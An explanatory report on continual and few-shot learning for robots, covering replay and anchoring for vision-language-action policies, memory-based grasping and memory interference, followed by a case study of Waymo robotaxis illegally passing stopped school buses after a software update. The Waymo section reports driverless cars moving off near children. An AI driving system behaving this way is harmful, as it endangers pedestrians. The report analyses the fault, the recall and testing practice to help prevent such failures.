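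They attribute the problem to the views missing from the store. The policy is now trained on the stove instruction only with the 100 stored frames, and every other view of the kitchen comes with the cabinet instruction. A policy that heads for the cabinet on everything except those 100 frames therefore gets a good training score. Replaying the same frames more often can't change that, and doubling the number of replayed frames in each update did not stop the takeover.

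Measurements inside the network fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues compared the policy's predictions under the stove instruction before and after it learned the cabinet task. Although all the frames came from the same demonstrations, the predictions changed 22 times as much on frames outside the store as on stored ones in one training run, and 68 times as much in the other.

Policies may also make little use of an instruction's meaning. In 2023, Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions for their small policies with labels such as "Task 5" and found no significant difference. A policy that uses instructions only as labels need not learn to connect the word "stove" with the stove in the image.

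The proposed remedy, Cross-Instruction Anchoring, is a form of distillation that pairs new images with old instructions:

1. Before the new task, the method freezes a copy of the policy as a teacher.
2. It takes up to 1,000 frames from the new demonstrations and gives each a randomly chosen old instruction.
3. During training, it penalizes the new policy for responding differently from the teacher on these pairs.

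For a VLA with an action head like Pi0's, the training loss is

L = L_replay + α · average of ‖v_new − v_teacher‖²

where L_replay covers the new demonstrations and the stored frames, and v is the change that each policy predicts for the same partly formed movement. Chen and colleagues set α to 1. In the kitchen example, a picture from the cabinet demonstrations appears with the instruction to use the stove, and the new policy must respond as the old one would have. The method stores no additional old demonstrations.

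Giving the teacher the old instruction prevents its untrained response to the new one from competing with the correct movement from the demonstration. Zhao and colleagues tested ordinary distillation, in which the teacher responds to the new instruction, with Pi0 on the goal suite. It scored 9 for learning new tasks, compared with 85 for replay alone. Its forgetting score was excellent, at −47, because the policy had learned so little.

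Chen and colleagues tested anchoring on three VLAs with LIBERO's demonstrations and 100 stored frames per task. These are the final success rates after ten tasks:

| Policy | Object suite, replay | Object suite, with anchoring | Three suites, replay | Three suites, with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenVLA | 62.8% | 74.7% | 52.7% | 71.5% |
| Pi0.5 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 84.9% | 95.5% | 72.5% | 92.6% |

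For all three policies, the gain was smallest on the object suite. For QwenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, it was largest on the goal suite, where all tasks share a kitchen scene and differ only in the instruction. Anchoring therefore probably matters less for learning a new object than for learning a second use for a familiar one. With QwenVLA on the object suite, an older method did just as well. It combined replay with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the penalty on changes to important weights, and reached 74.5%. EWC had done little on its own in the March study, so it may be more useful as an addition to replay.

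The same failure occurred on a real arm. Chen and colleagues taught Pi0.5 to put an orange on a cutting board (47 demonstrations), move sliced starfruit to a plate (71), and put an orange in a bowl (66). With replay alone, success on the cutting-board task fell from 90% to 20%, and in 12 of 20 trials the robot moved the orange toward the bowl instead. With anchoring, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. Success averaged 60% over all three tasks with replay and 92% with anchoring.

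Results were weaker in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 52 or 53 demonstrations per task. Anchoring raised the average success rate over five tasks from 24% to 32%, but the robot almost never turned the microwave on with either method. Anchoring also preserves any mistakes in the teacher's responses. Each training update took about 70% longer than with replay alone.

Zhao and colleagues proposed almost the same idea in the same month. Their version also estimates whether the objects named in an old instruction appear in the new images. If they don't, it searches the stored frames for a better match or skips the pair. This check matters when scenes differ, because a teacher's response to "put the bowl on the stove" may not be useful for an image without a bowl or a stove. With 1% replay, the method raised Pi0's final success rate from 67% to 78% on the goal suite and from 34% to 49% on the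 longer tasks.

On five tasks with a physical arm and 5% replay, it reached 86%, compared with 78% for replay alone and 16% for plain sequential training. The paper's main text does not give the number of demonstrations for these tasks.

### Doing without old demonstrations

None of these remedies fully replaces stored data. When Chen and colleagues removed the stored data, anchoring raised QwenVLA's final success rate on the goal suite from 9% to only 22%. The experiments in this section test only the tasks taught in the sequence, so they don't measure how many of the VLA's original skills survive.

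*SAMBAR* (2026), a paper on learning without replay, describes several alternatives. Developers can give each task its own weights, or they can average the weights of a newly trained policy with those of the pretrained one, which can restore some earlier abilities. Averaging works because policies trained from the same starting point often remain similar enough that a mixture of their weights still functions. A more cautious option is to leave the policy's weights unchanged and let the robot look up a stored demonstration when it meets a new object.

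## Grasping new objects from stored demonstrations

A robot can get better at picking up unfamiliar objects without retraining by storing the results of earlier attempts and looking them up. *Continual Learning for 6-DoF Grasp Synthesis via Experience and Demonstrations* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for an arm with a two-fingered gripper. "6-DoF" means the system chooses three coordinates for the gripper's position and three angles for its orientation. The system works from a single depth image, which records the distance to each visible surface.

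In 2020, Patten, Park and Vincze built a robot that stored successful grasps and reused them on objects with similar shapes. The newer system also learns from failed grasps.

### Proposing and scoring a grasp

For each scene, the system proposes many grasps, scores them and carries out the best one. To propose grasps, it picks points on the visible surfaces, estimates which way the surface faces at each one, and aligns the fingers to close in that direction. It also proposes grasps from straight above, which help with screwdrivers and other thin objects whose sides hardly show up in a depth image. It then discards any grasp that the arm can't reach or that would cause a collision.

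Scoring takes three steps:

1. The system cuts out the surface points within 5.5 centimeters of the proposed grasp.
2. A frozen network, the encoder, turns these points into 32 numbers.
3. The system looks up the 100 stored grasps with the most similar numbers, each labeled as a success or a failure.

The memory starts with grasps from simulated training, and every new attempt adds an entry. The robot labels these itself by checking whether something has kept its fingers from closing completely. Each stored grasp counts with a weight of

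w = ρ · exp(−distance² / 0.3)

where the distance is between the two lists of 32 numbers, and ρ is 1 for a grasp from the original training and 3 for a later attempt. If S is the total weight of the successes and F that of the failures, then

score = (0.1 + S) / (1 + S + F)

The original grasps can contribute at most 10 to S + F, so that they don't drown out new experience.

Suppose the robot is evaluating a grasp at the end of a ladle's handle, and the original grasps give S = 8 and F = 2. The score is 8.1/11 = 0.74. If the ladle slips, the failure adds 3 to F and the score falls to 0.58. After three failures it is 0.41, and a grasp elsewhere on the ladle will probably score higher. On the real robot, repeated attempts did move the grasps on a ladle closer to its center of mass.

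### What a demonstration adds

Scoring can only choose among the grasps the system proposes. When the robot saw a shampoo bottle from its thin side, the depth image missed much of the bottle, so the system did not reliably propose gripping it around the wider side. A user can supply the missing grasp by moving an on-screen model of the gripper into place. Each gripper position counts as one shot, and the user can add it after the robot finishes its attempt.

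The system stores the demonstration in its scoring memory as a success, with enough weight to give the demonstrated grasp the highest score. In the ladle example, the previous best grasp has odds of success of 8.1 to 2.9, or about 2.8. The system raises the demonstrated grasp's odds to 3.8, a score of 0.79. If that grasp started with S = 1 and F = 3, the demonstration needs a weight of 13.7, more than four times that of an ordinary attempt.

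A second memory lets the robot reuse the demonstration on other objects. It stores the surface within 4 centimeters of the demonstrated grasp and the gripper's position relative to that surface. In a new scene, the system compares the stored surface with up to 100 places and discards poor matches. It then shifts and turns the stored surface to line it up with each remaining place, and applies the same movement to the stored gripper position to propose a new grasp. The system checks and scores this proposal like any other, so it can reject a grasp that fits the shape well but has failed before.

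In a small test on three difficult objects, with 20 attempts each, demonstrations reduced failures from 7 to 3 on a toilet-cleaner bottle, from 5 to 2 on the shampoo bottle, and from 6 to 4 on a rubber duck.

### Ten categories in sequence

The main simulated test used 443 objects that were not in the original training set, in ten categories such as bowls, mugs, pliers and model airplanes. In each category, the robot made 100 attempts and received at most five demonstrations. These are the average success rates when it adapted to each category separately:

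| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 94.6% |
| Recalled demonstrations only | 85.6% |
| Scoring from attempts only | 97.1% |
| Full system | 98.1% |
| EdgeGraspNet, before fine-tuning | 92.9% |
| EdgeGraspNet, after fine-tuning | 93.5% |

Fine-tuning EdgeGraspNet, an existing grasping network, took an hour per category on a desktop graphics card, while adding entries to the memory took almost no time. The fine-tuning used the same 100 attempts but no demonstrations, so the fairest comparison is with the version of the memory method that scores from attempts only. That version gained 2.5 points, while EdgeGraspNet gained 0.6.

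Schiavi and colleagues then had the robot learn the ten categories one after another, testing it after each one on all the categories learned so far. The final average success rate was 97.8%. The largest loss was 2.4 percentage points, when success on animal figures fell from 95.7% to 93.3% after the robot learned mugs. Each test had 1,000 attempts, so chance can shift such a difference by about two points. Backward transfer, calculated from the published scores, was only −0.7 points.

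The sequence was a weak test of forgetting, though, because practicing on one category evidently helps with others. After the robot had practiced only on model airplanes, its success on bowls rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, and its average over all ten categories rose from 94.6% to 96.8%, about two thirds of the eventual gain. Schiavi and colleagues also note that the categories do not strongly conflict. The researchers did not run a fine-tuned network through the same sequence, so we can't tell how much it would have forgotten.

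On the real robot, they used 54 objects and allowed up to 50 attempts per category, with a demonstration after each failure:

| Objects | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control objects | 80.0% | 93.2% |
| Mugs and bowls | 92.7% | 100% |
| Kitchen tools | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Pliers | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Screwdrivers | 85.7% | 96.0% |
| Toys | 83.6% | 94.4% |

For the real robot, the researchers merged the six separate memories instead of having it learn the categories in sequence. They tested the merged memory on scenes with mixed objects, where the success rate was 89.6%, compared with 72.4% without adaptation. They did not retest it on each category, so a drop in performance on one category could have gone unnoticed.

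Merging may let robots in different homes pool their experience, but probably only if they share an encoder. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites earlier research which found that a language model can perform worse with another model's memory than with no memory.

### A short code for the current conditions

Sometimes a familiar object behaves differently than before. A handful of chopped green onions can look the same as yesterday's but weigh more because the onions are wetter or more tightly packed. *Few-Shot Adaptation to Non-Stationary Environments via Latent Trend Embedding for Robotics* (Fujii, Kameda et al., 2026) addresses this problem for factory robots that must pick up a set weight of food.

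Their network predicts the weight of a grasp from a depth image, how deep the gripper will go, and a latent code, which is a short list of numbers that stands for the current conditions. Training adjusts the codes together with the network's final layers. Because each grasp has its own code, the code could simply store that grasp's weight. To prevent this, training penalizes sudden jumps between the codes of successive grasps.

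In a new session, the weights stay frozen and the system adjusts only the code, using five to ten weighed grasps. If the network predicts 20 grams where the scale reads 25, the system changes the code to bring the predictions closer to the measured weights. Because the weights never change, restoring an old code brings back the old predictions exactly. But the robot still has to find the right code when old conditions return, and the researchers did not test whether it can.

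Fujii and colleagues trained the network on 18 sessions with onions or chili peppers, each with 45 grasps, and held out one session for each food. The published results are plots in which the codes for the held-out sessions fall among the training codes. They give no prediction errors before and after adaptation, so it is unclear whether adaptation made the robot better at picking up the right weight. Both foods were also in the training data, so the held-out sessions tested new conditions but no new objects.

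### Lessons from the robot's own attempts

*Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LEXP, a system that stores a robot's experience as text. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, controls a two-armed robot by choosing one action at a time based on camera images. LEXP adds a planner, which divides the task into steps, and an experience module, which writes down lessons. Each lesson records what the robot tried, what happened, when the lesson applies and what remains uncertain. Before each action, the module turns the relevant lessons into brief advice. If a lesson conflicts with the current images, the images take precedence.

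For example, the robot had to move bread with a pair of tongs but couldn't see their tips properly. In its first attempt, it turned the tongs for a better view after 333 seconds. In the next two attempts, with the lesson stored, it took 88 and 83 seconds before it moved a camera on its free arm to inspect the tips.

The researchers ran 12 tasks three times each. Astra succeeded in 2 of the 36 trials without any history, in 19 with a record of its recent images, actions and results, and in 23 with LEXP. Most of the improvement therefore came from the plain record, and the four extra successes with LEXP could easily be chance. On three of the tasks, LEXP succeeded in seven of nine trials, compared with three of nine when it could not keep lessons. But those three tasks account for LEXP's whole net gain over the plain record, so the results on them may overstate the method's benefit.

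The lessons came from the robot's own attempts, each with up to 100 actions, not from demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues did not retest the robot on earlier tasks after it had learned later ones, so they did not measure retention.

A demonstration can also serve as context for a frozen model. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* presents a robot model that can learn a task from a single example. IoT Tech News reports that even a demonstration recorded in a simulator worked as a prompt for a real robot.

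### How a frozen system can still get worse

Like a new prototype in a classifier, a new memory entry can change how a robot handles an object it already knew, even with frozen weights. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) borrows two terms from psychology for the ways entries can interfere with each other. In proactive interference, the system keeps using an old entry after a valid correction. In retroactive interference, a new entry displaces an old one that the system still needs.

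The pliers caused a conflict of this kind. The robot could not distinguish one pair from the others by shape, but grasps that worked on the others tended to fail on that pair, and vice versa. The system therefore chose the grasp that worked best on average and kept failing on the odd pair. More attempts would not solve this, because the robot would need another clue, such as color, to tell that pair from the others.

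Interference also depends on the encoder. Schiavi and colleagues repeated the ten-category sequence with an encoder trained only to predict whether a grasp would succeed, whereas their usual encoder must also preserve enough detail to reconstruct the shape of the surface. With the simpler encoder, learning mugs reduced success on bowls from 98.7% to 91.9%, below its level before any adaptation, even though no weights changed during the sequence. This encoder had probably discarded details that distinguish a mug's surface from a bowl's, so experience with one affected the scores of the other.

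A robot can also recall a memory that looks right but no longer applies. Bhattacharjya, Ju and colleagues (2026) call this a memory trap in *MemoGuard*. They simulated a robot inspecting corridors, then changed the conditions, for example by blocking a route or lowering the battery. When the robot simply repeated the action from the most similar memory, it completed 32.6% of its missions. Requiring a closer match hardly helped. Success rose to 84.2% when the robot first checked that the route was open, the battery was sufficient and the action had usually worked before. If a memory failed the check, a small language model chose the action.

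Irrelevant memories can also lower a robot's success rate. *RoboMME-Interference* (Rathi, 2026) gave a version of the robot policy Pi0.5 a demonstration of the current task, followed by recordings of unrelated ones. Success over nine simulated tasks was 45.3% with the demonstration alone and 19.3% after seven unrelated recordings, about the same as with an empty memory. The policy samples a fixed number of frames from its whole history, so each added recording leaves fewer frames from the demonstration. When Rathi added a search for the recording that looked most like the current view, success stayed at about 44%. But the search was easy because the current view resembled the demonstration, and none of the other recordings contradicted it.

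A model may also damage text lessons like LEXP's when it rewrites them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 solve visual puzzles using a memory. Its accuracy was 43.2% when it repeatedly rewrote its lessons and 76.6% when it stored the original solved examples. Rewriting had merged unrelated lessons and removed the conditions under which they applied. LEXP's lessons do state when they apply, but LEXP also revises and condenses them between attempts, and Zeng and colleagues did not test what happens after many revisions.

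### What a growing memory costs

Storage is a minor problem for the grasping system. Its memory grew from 1.20 to 1.35 megabytes over the ten categories, and scoring slowed from 50 to 60 milliseconds per scene. But searching the demonstrations took 700 milliseconds, which roughly doubled the total planning time to 1.5 seconds on a powerful desktop computer. Deleting entries would speed up the search, but the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) points out that the robot may still need what it deletes.

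LEXP's lessons take up space in the model's prompt, and Zeng and colleagues do not report how that space grows with the number of lessons. A latent code is only a few numbers, but estimating a new one requires another five to ten grasps, each of them weighed.

Schiavi and colleagues limit the search to one second per scene, divided equally among the demonstrations. Their robot had fewer than 50, so each took at least 14 milliseconds on average. With 500 demonstrations, each would get only 2 milliseconds, and the robot might fail to find a match for one still in its memory. The researchers suggest searching only the demonstrations for the relevant kind of object, which would require the robot to recognize the object first.

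## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

A machine that recognizes an object still has to respond to it correctly. Drivers in the United States may usually pass a bus that has pulled over. But when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from its side, they have to stop and wait until the signals end. During the 2025–26 school year, driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, repeatedly passed school buses that were showing these signals.

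School buses were hardly a new object for Waymo's cars, which had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. The cars had trouble with an exception to an ordinary traffic rule, and that exception depends on a signal. They also seem to have lost an ability, since Waymo traced the behavior to a software update. The evidence comes from regulators, school districts and Waymo's statements rather than a controlled test, because the events happened in ordinary service.

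### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street while children were getting off. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and down the road past the extended stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation on October 17. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA considered similar earlier incidents likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

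All 519 school buses in the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas carry cameras that record passing cars. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, these cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19 and November 14. The district put the average at 1.5 a week. In one video, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

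*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, gives the company's explanation. Waymo's software already had a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A version released on August 20 and broadly deployed in mid-September changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm.

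So the feature that made the cars move had been harmless until the predictions it relied on changed. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their laser-scan detector: its frozen output branches scored far worse once the features they used had changed. However, Waymo does not say whether it had retrained a neural network or changed the prediction method in some other way, so the recall report shows that an update broke an existing behavior but not that catastrophic forgetting was the cause.

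Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. On October 30 the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and it updated all the affected cars between November 5 and November 17. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The vehicles already had the November software update, so the recall did not involve another repair. Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, counts the recall as one of two failed fixes, but NHTSA's recall report describes only the November update.

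### Did the fix work?

Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of November 5, which assured the district that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the fix didn't work, because they all happened by November 14, when Waymo was still installing the new software and some cars may have been running the old version.

Later incidents are harder to excuse. In a video from December 1, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. By mid-January the total in Austin had reached 24 incidents, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

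That makes five more violations in about nine weeks, or roughly 0.6 a week. Excluding about three weeks of school holidays, the rate is nearly 0.9 per school week, still below the earlier 1.5. With so few incidents, part of the drop could be chance. The drop is consistent with Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but the violations had not stopped.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not reached a finding, but the query could lead it to demand a new or wider recall.

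The various counts cover different periods and different things:

| What was counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Violations recorded in Austin | August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 |
| Citations Waymo attributes to the software fault | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 |
| All Austin violations | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Violations recorded in Atlanta | By mid-December 2025 | At least 6 |
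| Incidents known to NHTSA | Most after November 17, 2025 | Confidential |

The Atlanta figure comes from Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's total is blacked out in the public filing. If that total includes all 19 early Austin violations, NHTSA must know of at least 20 incidents after the software fix.

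The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 13 weeks before November 17 and 28 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed. The weekly rate would have fallen from about 1.5 to 0.8. Waymo's fleet was also growing, which would add incidents even if each car behaved the same.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny could not verify this. Citations are also a narrower measure than incidents, which under NHTSA's definition include passing a bus just as the stop arm begins to extend. Still, if the claim is right, it is fairly strong evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has cameras. At the rate seen between mid-November and mid-January, Austin would have had around 17 more violations in the roughly 20 school weeks from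 April to early November. The November 2025 fix may have solved part of the problem and later changes more of it, but Waymo has not published what it changed after that fix.

### Recognizing the bus, reading its lights and staying put

To handle a school bus correctly, a car has to detect the bus, recognize whether its signals are on, stop, and stay stopped until they turn off. A detector's average precision measures only the first step, or the first two if the test has a separate class for buses with their signals on. The recall report describes a failure at the last step. The car had detected the bus and was stopping or had stopped, but the software then gave priority to something else. Training the detector on more pictures of school buses would not have corrected this failure.

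The January 12, 2026, incident in Austin had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was driving toward a school bus on a street without a median, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

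The question suggests that the software could not determine the state of the signals on its own. If so, the car was sensible to stop and ask for help, and the human answer was wrong. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not cover why the worker answered that way or whether the car would have stayed stopped without an answer.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the robotaxi did no worse than the drivers around it. But Waymo can change the procedure for its whole fleet. It could, for example, require a second person to confirm any answer that would send a car past a school bus. A mistaken "no" can put a child at risk, while a mistaken "yes" only delays the car, so a "no" should require more evidence.

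Some incidents may fit neither explanation. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recall report does not match the videos, because many of the cars never visibly stopped or even slowed. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for the Austin district, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. A car that never slows may have missed the bus, misread its signals, or correctly identified both and planned badly, and a video from the bus cannot show which of these happened.

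Other causes may also have contributed to the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone recorded 19 violations in a period that began about five weeks earlier. Some of the other seven may have occurred before the new software was widely deployed, or Waymo may have attributed them to something else. The recall report also lists "other enhancements" to behavior around school buses in the November software but does not describe them.

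Koopman's own explanation is more speculative. He suspects that Waymo had recently moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network does much of the processing that turns sensor data into driving decisions. He expects such systems to do better in ordinary traffic but to be harder to correct in unusual cases. Waymo has not confirmed such a change. The recall report mentions a new prediction method, which is consistent with his suspicion but does not prove it.

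A similar problem occurred at closed roads, where a temporary sign or barrier also overrode what the car could normally do there. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December 2025, the Austin district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for further tests. Hafezizadeh said that Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and the session lasted four hours. WIRED reported in March 2026 that Waymo collected data there on the buses' light signals. Waymo called the session a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement that Koopman quotes.

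This looks like the situation that few-shot learning is meant for. It is sensible to include several makes of bus, since their lights may differ in position, brightness and flashing pattern. At ten frames per second, Waymo could have recorded 144,000 frames in four hours with a single camera, but those frames would show only seven buses in one place.

Hafezizadeh said there were two or three more violations after the session. We can learn little from this about the value of the data, because Waymo has not said whether it used them for training or only for testing, or when any resulting software reached the cars. It has also not published how well the cars recognized bus signals before and afterwards, or whether any other ability got worse, so the case provides no measurement of few-shot learning or forgetting.

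The collected data would help most if misread signals were the cause. They might not help at all with the fault described in the recall report, because even a perfect reading of the lights would not keep the car stopped if another part of the software gave moving a higher priority.

A company with a fleet can also collect examples from its cars on the road, a much larger source than a parking lot. At a Tesla event in 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, described how Tesla's detector reported a car carrying a bicycle on its back as two objects. Engineers used the example to request similar images from customers' cars, labeled each car and its bicycle as one object, and retrained the detector. A few examples served as a search query that could return a much larger training set. This is a practical way around the poor results that camera detectors get from a handful of labeled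 boxes, but it requires a fleet and a team of annotators, and it works only if the object is common enough for other cars to have recorded it.

Searching by appearance is also better suited to finding unusual objects than driving mistakes. A search for school buses with flashing lights would mostly return encounters that went well. To find the ones that didn't, a company also has to search by what its car did, for instance by selecting every recording in which the car moved while a stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's recall report, Waymo found its first known case, on September 22, through field monitoring. But a search of the car's behavior depends on the same perception software that may have failed. If a car never detected the stop arm, its records may not mark the event as a violation. The cameras on Austin's buses provided an independent check.

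### Testing an update for lost abilities

For a driving system, retesting every earlier task means running each new release through recorded or simulated situations that the previous release handled correctly. Such a test could have missed the school-bus fault in the August release if it ended once the car had stopped for the bus, because the error came later, while the car was waiting. To catch the fault, the test would have to continue until the bus retracted its arm.

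It would also need many encounters. If a release fails once in 1,000 encounters, the chance that it gets through n independent ones without an error is

(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

For n = 3,000, this is about 5%. A developer who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence therefore needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and those encounters must vary as much as real ones do. Simulation can provide that many, but the simulated bus, children and traffic must behave realistically, particularly when the fault is in how the system predicts what others will do.

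Companies also install new software on a few cars first. Waymo's faulty release was dated August 20 but did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known error came on September 22. A small trial can easily miss a problem this rare. Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 200 cars, so 1.5 violations a week meant one per car every 133 weeks. If 20 cars had tried the release for four weeks, they would have averaged 0.6 violations, with about a 55% chance of having none.

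Koopman argues that Waymo's 100 million miles are weak evidence about its current software because the cars drove most of them with earlier versions. If the August release caused the fault, safe encounters with school buses before August are no evidence of how the new version would behave. The earlier miles are still useful as a source of test cases.

Waymo said in December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman disputes this, comparing 24 violations among 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100, with roughly 1 per 100 for other cars in Austin. He also cites the district's finding that about 98% of drivers who received one violation did not receive a second.

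Neither comparison is satisfactory, because Waymo published no figures to support its claim and Koopman counts cars instead of encounters. NHTSA's estimates of 2,000 vehicles and two million miles a week imply about 1,000 miles a week per robotaxi, several times what a typical private car covers, so each robotaxi meets more school buses. Most of the 24 violations he cites also came before the fix was complete. The useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, for each software version. On December 3, 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

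In the same letter, NHTSA asked how Waymo detects stopped school buses, how it checks that its cars obey the buses' signals, and what tests it had run. It also asked about every relevant software change since March 2020. Detailed answers, if published, would come close to a public account of how an operator tests for lost abilities, but they may never become public. NHTSA asked many of the same questions in a separate investigation of a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica, and the public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions without the answers.

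### What the rules require of an update

In the United States, a manufacturer can install new driving software without NHTSA's prior approval, but federal law requires it to report and remedy any safety defects it finds. Waymo could therefore repair its cars in November and file the recall in December. Much of the recall procedure was unnecessary here because it assumes that owners must be told to bring their cars in, and Waymo owned all the cars. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that the company wants further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

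The recall process can work quickly when the manufacturer finds the fault itself. Waymo finished installing its fix eight weeks after the first known error. But the regulator, NHTSA, checks the remedy afterwards, and it opened its recall query almost a year later.

The European Union and Japan apply UN Regulation No. 156, which requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates, including assessing whether an update affects other systems the vehicle needs for safe operation. This requirement addresses the kind of problem Waymo had, when a change to its predictions affected a feature it had not meant to alter. However, an assessment will still miss any side effect that nobody thinks to look for and no test reveals.

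A company can also stop using an ability it no longer trusts. Every driverless system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its developer intends it to drive. Koopman argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from this domain until it solved the problem, for example by avoiding bus routes at school times or by treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading children. Austin ISD asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days, but the company declined.

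Suspending service for more than eight hours a day would have been expensive and would have removed cars that Waymo considers safer than human drivers. Treating every stopped school bus as active would have cost much less. The cars would sometimes have waited behind a parked bus unnecessarily, but they would not have had to read its lights correctly. The rule would still have failed when a car did not detect the bus or another part of the software overrode the decision to wait.
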